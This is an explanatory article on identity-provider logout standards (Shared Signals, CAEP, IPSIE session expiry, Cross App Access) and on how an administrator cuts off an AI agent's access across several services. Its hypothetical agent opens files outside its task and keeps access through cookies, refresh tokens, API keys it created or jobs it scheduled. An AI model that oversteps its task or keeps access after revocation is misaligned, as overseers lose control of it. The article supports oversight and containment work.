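Okta can end sessions only in applications that accept its logout requests. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes OpenID Connect, is working on two approaches that any identity provider could use. The Shared Signals Framework lets a provider notify an application that a session has ended. Under IPSIE, a set of rules for workplace logins, the provider sets an end time for the application's session at login, and the application ends the session at that time without another message.

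A report can take effect within seconds, but it may never arrive. An end time covers that case because it still works if the network fails later. Nobody can bring the end time forward, though, so ending a session early still takes a report.

### Setting up a stream

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a sender and a receiver exchange security events over a stream, a standing arrangement that covers which events the sender reports, about whom, and by what route. The sender is often an identity provider, but it can also be another system, such as a tool for managing company laptops.

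If a payroll application wants to know when the identity provider ends a session, it first sets up a stream:

1. Payroll reads the provider's settings from a standard web address, which ends in `/.well-known/ssf-configuration`.
2. It asks the provider to create a stream and lists the events it wants.
3. The provider replies with an identifier for the stream and a list of the events it will actually send.
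4. Payroll adds the people it wants to receive events about, unless the provider includes everyone by default.
5. Payroll asks for a verification event, a test message that shows whether the stream works.

The list in the third step can be shorter than the one payroll requested. In the specification's example, the receiver requests three event types and gets two because the sender doesn't support the third. The fourth step can also fail without an error. A provider may accept a request to add someone and then send no events about that person, partly so that outsiders can't use these requests to find out who has an account.

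The verification event is useful because revocations are rare. If payroll receives nothing for a month, either nobody's session has ended early or the stream is broken, and a test message can show which.

A stream can also lapse. If the provider sets an inactivity timeout, payroll has to contact the provider's stream management service before each timeout expires, because receiving pushed events doesn't count as activity. Otherwise, the provider may pause, disable or delete the stream. The provider must notify payroll before pausing or disabling it, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues set no such rule for deletion. During a pause, the provider should keep new events and send them later, although it may drop some. It keeps none for a disabled stream.

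### Push and poll

With push delivery, the provider's server sends each event to payroll's server. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* instructs the receiver to validate the event, store it and immediately reply with HTTP 202; any further work should wait until after the reply. A provider's log can therefore show a successful delivery before payroll has tried to end the session. In back-channel logout, by contrast, an application replies with 200 only after it has logged the user out.

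Backman and colleagues let developers decide how to handle failed deliveries. The provider can retry, or it can queue the event for somebody to examine, which would give an administrator a list of applications to check by hand.

With poll delivery, payroll contacts the provider at intervals and collects any waiting events. This works even if payroll is behind a firewall that blocks incoming requests, where back-channel logout can't reach it. But polling delays events, by up to a minute if payroll polls once a minute. If payroll stops polling for too long, the provider may discard the waiting events, according to the IETF's *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*.

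### The session-revoked event

The framework covers how events are delivered, and other specifications define most of the events themselves. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight, including a changed password, a laptop that no longer meets company rules, and a revoked session. The idea is the same as in Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, but any vendor can use CAEP.

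If an administrator ends an AI agent's session at ten in the morning, the event for payroll could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payroll.example.net",
  "jti": "b81d40e6",
  "iat": 1796464803,
  "txn": "5520173",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "https://login.example.com",
      "sub": "248289761001"
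    },
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "08a5019c" }
  },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796464800,
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Agent opened files outside its task" }
    }
  }
}
```

The event is a signed token, like the logout token in back-channel logout. `event_timestamp` gives the time of the revocation, and `iat` gives the time the provider issued the event, here three seconds later. When several events, such as a session revocation and a password change, have the same cause, the provider can give them the same `txn` value so that an investigator can connect them.

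The event has no expiry time because it records something that has already happened. If the payroll application is offline for three hours, it can still act on the event when it comes back, whereas a logout token valid for two minutes would have expired.

The `sub_id` field determines which sessions the event covers:

| What the event identifies | Sessions it covers at payroll |
|---|---|
| The user | All the employee's sessions |
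| The user and a session | That session |
| The user and a device | The employee's sessions on that device |

The last option could help when somebody steals a laptop, because the administrator doesn't need to know any session IDs. But payroll must have recorded which device each session belongs to. Otherwise it has to make a "best effort", and it might also end the session on the employee's phone or not end any session.

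A provider can prevent such guesses by declaring the device field critical. A receiver that can't interpret a critical field must discard the whole event. This keeps the phone logged in, but it also leaves the thief's session open on the stolen laptop, which is worse than ending too many sessions.

CAEP covers "robotic users" as well as human ones, so an event can identify an AI agent with its own account the same way it identifies an employee. If an agent works under an employee's account, the event has to identify the agent's session or device.

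### A report is not an order

The payroll application can receive a valid session-revoked event, confirm receipt and leave the session open without breaking the delivery rules. CAEP events use a general format designed for statements of fact. *Security Event Token (SET)* (Hunt, Jones and colleagues, 2018), which defines that format, states that security events are "not commands issued between parties" and that the receiver decides what to do, if anything.

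This freedom makes sense for many events. If a laptop misses a security update, the payroll application might reasonably end the session while the canteen's menu page does nothing. A receiver may also get an event about a user it has no record of. The freedom makes less sense when an administrator has deliberately ended a session.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each sender and receiver pair choose how binding the events are, from useful information to mandatory enforcement. A company that wants the payroll application to end the session must therefore get the vendor to commit to that, for example in the contract. Global Token Revocation is stricter because an application that follows it must make the user log in again before issuing new tokens.

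Another draft, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), sets minimum requirements for senders and receivers so that products can work together with less negotiation. A product that offers session revocation must support the session-revoked event and include a reason for administrators. The draft doesn't explicitly require the receiver to end the session.

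The draft also sets a low minimum for identifying people. Products must support e-mail addresses and account identifiers. They must also support the format that CAEP's examples use for session IDs, but only for verification events. If a product meets only this minimum, an administrator may be unable to end an agent's session without also ending the employee's.

CAEP also has events that could expose a failed logout. An application can itself send events reporting that it has started a session (`session-established`) or seen one in use (`session-presented`). If the administrator revoked the agent's session at 10:00 and payroll reports seeing it in use at 10:20, the identity provider has evidence that the logout failed. This would be more informative than a success code because it reflects actual use. However, the interoperability draft doesn't require either event, and both add to the provider's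 record of what employees do.

### Final standards and early tests

The OpenID Foundation's members approved the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP on 2 September 2025, according to the foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*. They also approved RISC, a companion specification for events that affect whole accounts, such as a provider disabling an account because of hijacking. All three specifications are final, so developers can build on them without expecting the rules to change.

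The interoperability profile isn't final. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened a 60-day review on 27 July, but reviewers found problems. On 15 September the working group decided to revise the draft, then hold a 15-day review and another 60-day review. With the usual two-week vote afterwards, the profile could not be approved before mid-December 2026.

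Companies first tested their products against the final framework and CAEP in October 2025, at a conference in California. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) refers to eight organisations, but its table lists eight products from seven companies, because the security company SGNL entered two. Okta's Identity Threat Protection and SGNL's CAEP Hub passed as both senders and receivers, and products from Google, Jamf and Omnissa passed as senders. All five used push delivery. The other three products came from IBM, SailPoint and SGNL.

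The test supports the claim that products from different companies can exchange events in the agreed format, which is narrower than the Foundation's conclusion that real-time security coordination "is now a reality". The published results don't give delivery times or show whether a receiver ended anyone's session. Most of the products manage identities, devices or security, and none is a payroll system or similar application.

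Some companies already offer the feature to customers. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a service that automatically sends session revocation events when certain details in a person's record change, which could include the end of their employment. Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, list 15 adopters, including Apple, Cisco and Disney. Most of the list comes from a survey of participants at a test event in January 2025, so it is better evidence of interest in the framework than of how many applications act on the events.

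### An end time for OpenID Connect

SAML has long let an identity provider set the time by which an application's session must end, using the `SessionNotOnOrAfter` attribute. OpenID Connect had no equivalent. Neither an ID token's expiry time nor `max_age` lets the provider tell the payroll application to end its session at five o'clock.

The history of OpenID Connect suggests a reason. *OpenID Connect Enterprise Extensions 1.0* (Hardt and McGuinness, 2025) explains that the standard's first users were websites that offered personal logins to other applications. Companies later adopted it for their staff and added their own extensions for needs the original standard hadn't covered. A shopping site has little reason to let Facebook decide how long its customers stay logged in, but an employer may well want to decide how long its staff stay logged in to the payroll application.

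The OpenID Foundation set up a working group for IPSIE (Interoperability Profiling for Secure Identity in the Enterprise) in late 2024. The group's main task is to reduce the number of choices in existing standards. According to the foundation's *IPSIE Working Group Charter*, these standards have so many options that two products can follow the same standard and still not work together. Ghasemisharif and colleagues made a similar complaint about back-channel logout in 2018.

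In March 2025, Aaron Parecki, one of the group's two chairs, asked on GitHub in *SL1* (aaronpk, 2025) whether IPSIE should define a new field for the missing end time or leave this to the group responsible for OpenID Connect. IPSIE's charter discourages inventing new features, and the OpenID Connect group took on the work. In the meantime, Parecki's draft profile used a field that no standard had yet defined.

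### `session_lifetime` and `session_expiry`

The proposal has appeared under two names, which refer to different measurements. *IPSIE SL1 OpenID Connect Profile 1.0 Draft 00* (Parecki, 2025), dated 18 April, required the identity provider to put a `session_lifetime` in the ID token, giving the expected length of the application session in seconds. The draft contained no instruction for applications to follow this value. A revision from later that month, *IPSIE SL1 OpenID Connect Profile* (Parecki, 2025), added that the application must set its session to the same length.

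In June, Hardt and McGuinness instead defined `session_expiry`, the time at which a session created from the ID token must end, in seconds since the start of 1970. Auth0 has adopted this version and describes it as based on IPSIE, but the April drafts use the older name.

The difference matters when someone opens several applications during the day. For example, an employee starts a session at the identity provider at 9 a.m. that lasts until 5 p.m., and opens the payroll application at 1 p.m.

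| Field in payroll's ID token | Value | Payroll session ends |
|---|---|---|
| `session_lifetime`, always eight hours | 28800 | 21:00 |
| `session_lifetime`, time remaining | 14400 | 17:00 |
| `session_expiry` | 1796490000 | 17:00 |

If the provider sends a duration, it has to work out the remaining time for each application, or the payroll session will outlast the provider's own. It can avoid this by sending every application the same timestamp, but that depends on payroll's clock being right.

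The fields are not interchangeable. Software that read the duration 28800 as a timestamp would interpret it as 8 a.m. on 1 January 1970 and end the session immediately, while reading the timestamp 1796490000 as a duration would keep the session open for almost 57 years.

### How Auth0 applies the end time

Auth0 can sit between a company's identity provider and an application. When an employee logs in, Auth0 reads `session_expiry` from the provider's ID token and compares it with the customer's general maximum session length and any end time set by the customer's code. The Auth0 session ends at the earliest of the three. For example, if the provider's limit is five o'clock, the general maximum is three days and the customer's code sets four o'clock, the session ends at four.

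Auth0 doesn't automatically pass this time on to payroll, so the customer has to add a short piece of code that puts it into the ID token payroll receives. Payroll then has to end its session at that time. Auth0's own software libraries do this once the customer has added the code. Applications that don't use those libraries need their own code to end the session, and if a developer forgets it, payroll stays open and Auth0 receives no error.

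A missing value at the provider's end is much easier to notice, because the login fails with an error message if the customer has turned the feature on and the provider doesn't send `session_expiry`. This could lock out the customer's whole staff, so customers should try the feature on a test connection first. The feature doesn't work with Entra, because Microsoft doesn't include the field in its ID tokens.

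Auth0 fixes the time at login and doesn't change it when a program refreshes its tokens. Users already logged in when the customer turns the feature on have no such limit until their next login. Auth0 warns that the feature covers only scheduled expiry, and recommends back-channel logout for an employee who loses access mid-session.

For an employee who logs in at nine with an end time of five o'clock, and whose access an administrator revokes at ten, the payroll session would end as follows:

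| Situation | With a session-revoked event | With an end time | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Shortly after 10:00 | 17:00 | Shortly after 10:00 |
| The event never arrives | At payroll's own timeout | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| Payroll acts on neither | At payroll's own timeout | At payroll's own timeout | At payroll's own timeout |

An end time is therefore a useful backstop for any logout message, including those from earlier standards, but neither helps if the application ignores it.

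### IPSIE's session levels

IPSIE sorts its requirements into levels so that a company can ask a vendor for a specific one. In July 2025, Dean Saxe, the group's other chair, presented two tracks in *IPSIE WG Update* (Saxe, 2025), one for sessions (SL) and one for creating and removing accounts (IL). Higher levels add security features. The next month, Saxe explained the session track in more detail on GitHub (deansaxe, 2025).

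| Level | What it requires for ending application sessions |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The application sets the length of its session from the provider's login statement |
| SL2 and SL3 | The levels add logout started by the identity provider or by the application |

An application can meet SL1 and still have no way to log an employee out early. A company that wants to stop a compromised account or an AI agent quickly should ask for a higher level, and then test it.

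SL1 limits the damage from stolen access tokens. Under Parecki's drafts, a program that uses a token must prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. This requirement doesn't protect payroll's session cookie, which a thief could still copy and use until the session ends.

The levels were still changing when Saxe described them. The group hadn't decided, for instance, whether SL1 should also regulate the identity provider's session. It planned to deliver the OpenID Connect profile for SL1 in September 2025 and test products against it in December or January. The group was still working in late 2026, with a meeting on the OpenID Foundation's calendar for 3 November.

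### Choosing a session length

None of these documents gives a single correct session length. Ping Identity notes that some applications can reasonably ask for a login once a month, while financial applications often end sessions in less than an hour. A longer session gives a thief more time to use it, while a shorter one makes people log in more often.

The table shows this trade-off for an application that receives no logout messages. The averages hold if the administrator disables the account at a random moment during the session.

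| Session length | Longest access after disabling | Average access after disabling | Logins in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | Fewer than 1 |

If payroll sessions last one hour, a user may need eight logins a day but doesn't have to type a password each time. While the identity provider's session lasts, silent re-login can renew the payroll session each hour. Renewal stops once an administrator disables the account and ends the provider's session. A thief who has copied only the payroll application's cookie also loses access within the hour.

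Short application sessions can still cause users to lose work, and the frequent check-ins they require reduce privacy. The OpenID Foundation argues that shared signals free companies from choosing between constant logins and outdated ones. That is true for applications that receive the events and act on them. In other applications, a user whose account has been disabled can stay signed in until the session expires.

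Long-running AI agents make it harder to choose a session length. If an agent starts a 20-hour job in a browser at 6 p.m., an eight-hour session ends at 2 a.m. If an employee must confirm the next login on a phone, the job may stall until someone wakes up. A 24-hour session would avoid the interruption, but anyone who stole the agent's cookie could use it for up to 24 hours.

An agent with its own account and tokens is easier to handle, because software can renew a token every five minutes without interrupting anyone. An administrator can then stop the agent by refusing the next renewal. The company has to set the lifetimes of these tokens separately, because `session_expiry` applies only to sessions that begin with an ID token.

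An agent's software can plan for a fixed end time, which is an advantage over sudden revocation. Auth0 suggests that applications use the end time to warn people before their session expires. An agent's developer could use it to keep the agent from starting a batch of salary payments ten minutes before it loses access.

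## Ending one AI agent's access to six services

An administrator who wants to stop an AI agent may have to end its access to several services at once, each with its own way of doing so. The services and times in the following example are invented.

An agent has its own account at a company's identity provider. At 09:00 it signs in to six services through a browser on a remote computer. At 12:00 an administrator notices that the agent has opened files outside its task. The administrator ends the agent's identity-provider session and disables its account, but does nothing at the six services.

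| Service | What determines when access ends | Agent's access ends |
|---|---|---|
| A | An 8-hour session; no logout endpoint | 17:00 |
| B | A 12-hour session; front-channel logout only | 21:00 |
| C | Back-channel logout | Within seconds |
| D | Logout ends the web session, but the agent also has a refresh token from D | No fixed time |
| E | A 60-minute access token issued at 11:40 | 12:40 |
| F | A 4-hour limit set at login | 13:00 |

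Five minutes after the administrator acts, the agent can still use five of the six services.

| Time | Services the agent can still use | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | A, B, D, E, F | 5 |
| 13:05 | A, B, D | 3 |
| 17:05 | B, D | 2 |
| 21:05 | D | 1 |

B supports logout, but its logout address has to load in the agent's browser, and the administrator is at another computer. The agent's remaining access to D is harder to spot. D receives the logout message, ends its web session and replies that the logout succeeded, so the identity provider's log shows the same result for D as for C. But D gave the agent a refresh token that morning, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens without contacting the identity provider. Only D can revoke that token, because D issued it.

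A standing connection like D's can be dangerous even if the agent behaves well. Okta describes a breach at a developer platform where an employee had connected a corporate account to an outside AI tool. Attackers compromised the tool and used the connection to get into the company's internal systems, without exploiting a software flaw.

### How much time is left

If no revocation reaches a service, the remaining time is the session's lifetime minus its age. At 12:00 the sessions at A, B and F are three hours old, so A has five hours left, B has nine and F has one. E's token is 20 minutes old and has 40 minutes left. D's refresh token has no fixed lifetime, so its remaining time can't be calculated this way. If a revocation arrives before a session or token expires, access ends then, as it does at C.

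The sessions at A, B and F end at 17:00, 21:00 and 13:00 whether the administrator acts at 10:00 or at 12:00. Disabling the account only prevents the agent from starting new sessions. At E, acting earlier helps because the agent has to keep renewing its token. If the agent had last renewed it at 11:59, the token would work until 12:59. An administrator who doesn't know when the agent last renewed the token should therefore allow for its full lifetime.

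The calculation also assumes that using a session doesn't extend it. Suppose A ended sessions after 30 minutes without activity and had no other limit. A person who went to lunch would be logged out, but an agent that made a request every minute could keep its session open indefinitely.

### The chance that every service complies

If the administrator sends logout messages to n services, and each service ends the agent's access with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that all of them end it is pⁿ. With 20 services and a 95% chance at each, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one service keeps the agent logged in about 64% of the time.

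| Chance at each service | All 6 comply | All 20 comply | All 50 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of a complete logout from 20 services, a company would need each one to comply about 99.7% of the time. These percentages are assumptions, and a company would have to test its own services to get real ones.

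Logout failures at different services may not be independent, because services share software and infrastructure. If ten applications use the same login library, one bug can break logout in all ten. The identity provider may also send no logout messages, for example because nobody has configured it to send them when an administrator revokes access.

Services that share a cause of failure tend to fail together. In the extreme case, all 20 services depend on one component that works 95% of the time. The chance of a complete logout is then 95%, compared with 36% with independent failures, but in the other 5% of cases every service stays open. The average is one failure per logout in both cases. A company that sees several clean logouts in a row may therefore still be at risk of one that leaves many services open.

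Services also differ in how likely they are to comply. The chance of a complete logout is then the product of their separate probabilities, which is zero if any one of them is zero. In the six-service example, A can't receive a logout message and B can't receive one from the administrator's computer. Raising C's probability from 95% to 99% would not raise the chance of a complete logout until the company had found another way to end the agent's sessions at A and B.

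### The order of the response

Ending the agent's session at a service before acting at the identity provider can prolong the agent's access to that service. Suppose the agent is doing damage at A, and A's admin page can end a user's session. The administrator ends the session there at 12:00, before doing anything at the identity provider. At 12:01 the agent's browser returns to A, and silent re-login starts a new eight-hour session. The agent now has access until 20:01, three hours longer than if the administrator had left A alone.

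The identity provider therefore has to come first. Within it, the account comes before the sessions, because an agent that still has a working account and a password or key can log in again as soon as somebody ends its session. The order is:

1. Disable the agent's account at the identity provider.
2. Revoke its sessions and tokens there.
3. Revoke its grants, tokens and sessions at each service.
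4. Test each service.

Some products, such as AWS IAM Identity Center, need a different order, so a company should check for exceptions when it writes its procedure.

If the administrator controls the computer that the agent runs on, shutting it down can stop the agent's work at all six services immediately. The four steps are still necessary, because anyone who has copied the agent's cookies or tokens can use them from another computer.

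The first two steps may take a minute or two. The third takes longer because the administrator has to work through the services separately:

| Service | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|
| A | End the session with A's admin tools, or suspend the agent's account there | Request a page with the agent's cookie |
| B | Do the same, or open the logout page in the agent's browser | Request a page with the agent's cookie |
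| C | Nothing more, if C has confirmed the logout | Request a page with the agent's cookie |
| D | Revoke the refresh token and any access tokens obtained with it | Try to obtain a new access token, then try the old one |
| E | Revoke the access token if E checks for revocation; otherwise block the agent in E or wait until 12:40 | Call E's API with the old token |
| F | End the session with F's admin tools, or wait until 13:00 | Request a page with the agent's cookie |

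For the third step, suppose each service takes ten minutes and the administrator intends to finish all five open ones by 12:50. A, B and D would all stay open past 12:50 if nobody intervened, so their different end times don't matter yet, and the administrator should order them by how much harm the agent can do per minute in each. If A holds payroll data and D holds meeting notes, A should come before D, even though access to D would last longest.

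End times matter more when deciding which service to leave until last. E's token expires at 12:40, just as the administrator would reach E if it were last. Leaving E until then is a good choice only if the agent's access to it is harmless, because 40 minutes is a long time to leave an agent able to send payments.

To test whether a session has ended, the administrator should send a new request with the agent's old cookie or token, preferably for something harmless, because a page already open in the agent's browser doesn't show whether the service still accepts the session. The administrator should repeat the test several times over a few minutes, in case one of the service's servers still has a stored copy of the session.

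An administrator who doesn't have the agent's cookies or tokens can search each service's log for successful requests after the cut-off. A request at 12:20 shows that the logout failed. Finding none is weaker evidence that the logout worked, because the agent may have been idle.

Even a complete logout doesn't undo what the agent has done. In an interview reported by Wilson (2026) in *AI agent security goes beyond access*, theCUBE Research analyst Krista Case says that a kill switch stops future actions but doesn't deal with the agent's earlier changes or with work those changes have set off elsewhere. In the six-service example, the agent could have created an API key in D or scheduled a job in A during the morning. Neither depends on the agent's session, so either could continue to work after every service had rejected the agent's old cookies and tokens. The agent could also have passed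 part of its task to a second agent with its own account.

The administrator needs a list of the agent's services before starting the third step, and many companies may not have such a list. Case described a financial asset manager that found about 13,000 agents in its systems and considered only 1,000 of them valid. The administrator can start with the identity provider's login records, but they won't show a key someone pasted directly into an agent's settings.

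### When the agent uses a person's account

Suppose the agent has instead been working under an employee's account. Disabling the account at 12:00 also stops the employee from logging in, so the administrator has to work out whether they can stop the agent separately.

If the agent logged in through its own browser, the identity provider has separate sessions for the agent and the employee, and the administrator can sometimes end only the agent's. If the agent knows the employee's password, the administrator also has to change it, or the agent can log in again.

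The services may not be able to separate the agent from the employee as cleanly. C may log the employee out everywhere even if the logout token identifies only the agent's session. At A, the administrator may see two sessions under the same name and have to guess from the time or location which one is the agent's. D is easier because its refresh token belongs to the agent's software, so the administrator can revoke it without affecting the employee's browser session.

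If the agent works in the employee's own browser, logging out ends access for both of them, but the agent regains access when the employee logs back in. To prevent this, the employee has to remove or switch off the agent before logging in again.

When the administrator can't tell the sessions apart, it is safer to treat the whole account as compromised, go through all four steps, and then give the employee new credentials. The employee may lose an afternoon's work. The administrator also shouldn't re-enable the account too early. If A was rejecting the agent's old cookie only because the account was disabled, re-enabling the account at 14:00 could make the cookie work again until 17:00.

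A shared account also makes the investigation harder, because the logs may record the agent's actions as the employee's. Case recommends making a named person responsible for each agent, without letting the agent inherit all of that person's permissions. If the agent never had access to payroll, the administrator doesn't have to end its access there.

### Cross App Access

D's refresh token is a problem because it lets the agent renew its access without going through the identity provider. Cross App Access (XAA) addresses this by requiring an agent to get permission from the identity provider before using another service's API, and to return there when that permission expires. Okta led XAA's development, and an IETF working group is now turning it into a standard.

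Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define the exchange. For an agent that works on an employee's behalf, it goes like this:

1. The employee logs in through the identity provider, and the agent's software receives an ID token and sometimes a refresh token.
2. The agent sends one of these to the identity provider and asks for access to D. The provider checks the company's rules and, if they allow it, returns a signed grant that is valid only at D.
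3. The agent presents the grant to D's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
4. The agent uses the access token to call D's API.

D shouldn't issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the agent can present the same grant again if the grant is still valid and D allows reuse. Otherwise, the agent has to request a new grant from the identity provider. If the administrator has disabled the account, the provider refuses the request, and the agent's access to D ends when its last access token expires.

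The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), the broader draft on which XAA builds, explains this rule. A refresh token from the service would let a program get new access tokens after the user had logged out or lost access at the identity provider, as happens at D in the example.

The rule is a recommendation, so D could issue a refresh token anyway. MCP is the standard for connecting agents to tools, and in March 2026 a developer proposed code for its Java version that ignores such tokens. The proposal, prachi-okta's *feat: Add Enterprise Managed Authorization (SEP-990) support* (2026), explains that using them would bypass the identity provider's revocation rules. This protects a company whose agent runs that code unchanged, but not if an attacker has taken the refresh token and uses other software.

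### What Cross App Access leaves valid

XAA doesn't revoke access tokens that a service has already issued. The service sets their lifetime, and the draft contains no procedure for ending them early. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, the grant lasts five minutes, but the access token lasts 24 hours.

With those values, an agent could obtain a grant at 11:59, present it to D at 12:03 and receive an access token that works until 12:03 the next day. Disabling the account at 12:00 would not prevent this unless D checked the account's status itself. The longest possible delay is therefore the grant's remaining lifetime plus the access token's full lifetime.

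Short token lifetimes greatly reduce how long an agent keeps access after it is revoked. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) describes tests with Okta as the identity provider and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore running the agent. After a user's assignment to the agent was removed, Okta refused new requests within about one second, and the tokens already issued expired in less than five minutes. The grant and the access token each lasted five minutes, so an agent that saved an unused grant until just before it expired could in principle have kept access for almost ten minutes. The extra exchanges added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took around 30 seconds.

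The same test suggests that XAA could help with shared accounts, because removing one user's assignment to the agent stops the agent from acting for that person without disabling either account. In this setup, the access token also names both the user and the agent, which makes the logs easier to read. Other products may not do this, because Parecki and colleagues make the field naming the agent optional and leave its rules to later extensions.

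At the identity provider, disabling the account or withdrawing the agent's permission is safer than ending only the login session, because the provider has to check the company's rules before it issues each grant. The provider must reject a revoked refresh token, but the draft doesn't require it to check whether the login session behind an ID token still exists. An agent with an unexpired ID token might therefore still be able to get new grants after the session ends.

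XAA moves the long-lived token from the service to the identity provider, so Okta overstated the change when it announced in September 2025 that XAA "eliminates long-lived tokens". Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, which describes how Claude uses this method to connect to outside tools, explains that Claude receives a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to get new grants without involving the user. The connection lasts as long as that token remains valid. Moving the token is still an improvement, because an administrator can revoke one token at the identity provider instead of finding one at every service.

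Anthropic lets the services set the lifetime of access tokens and gives one hour as an example of a short lifetime. An hour is convenient for the user, who doesn't have to log in again when the token expires, but an administrator trying to stop an agent faces a lifetime 12 times as long as the five minutes in the Amazon test.

### Which services XAA can cover

XAA works only if the identity provider, the agent's software and the service all support it. Okta lists more than 25 early adopters, including Asana, Atlassian, Figma, Slack and Zoom. The Agentic AI Foundation says the version for MCP is now stable. According to the identity company WorkOS, Claude's version has moved from beta to general availability, with support from Datadog, Notion and Slack among others. These lists don't include how long each service's access tokens last. A company has to ask the service because, as Atlassian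 points out, XAA leaves each service in control of its own access tokens.

Since 19 November 2026, Okta has also accepted employees and agents whose accounts are at other identity providers that support XAA, such as Ping, Descope and Oracle. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) reports that all these agents appear in one directory and one audit trail. This could give an administrator much of the list needed for the third step.

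XAA also covers only API access. If D adopted it with one-hour access tokens and five-minute grants, and the agent had no other credentials for D, the agent's access to D would end by 13:05 instead of continuing indefinitely. Adding XAA at A and B wouldn't cancel the browser cookies the agent uses there, so the agent could still use A until 17:00 and B until 21:00.
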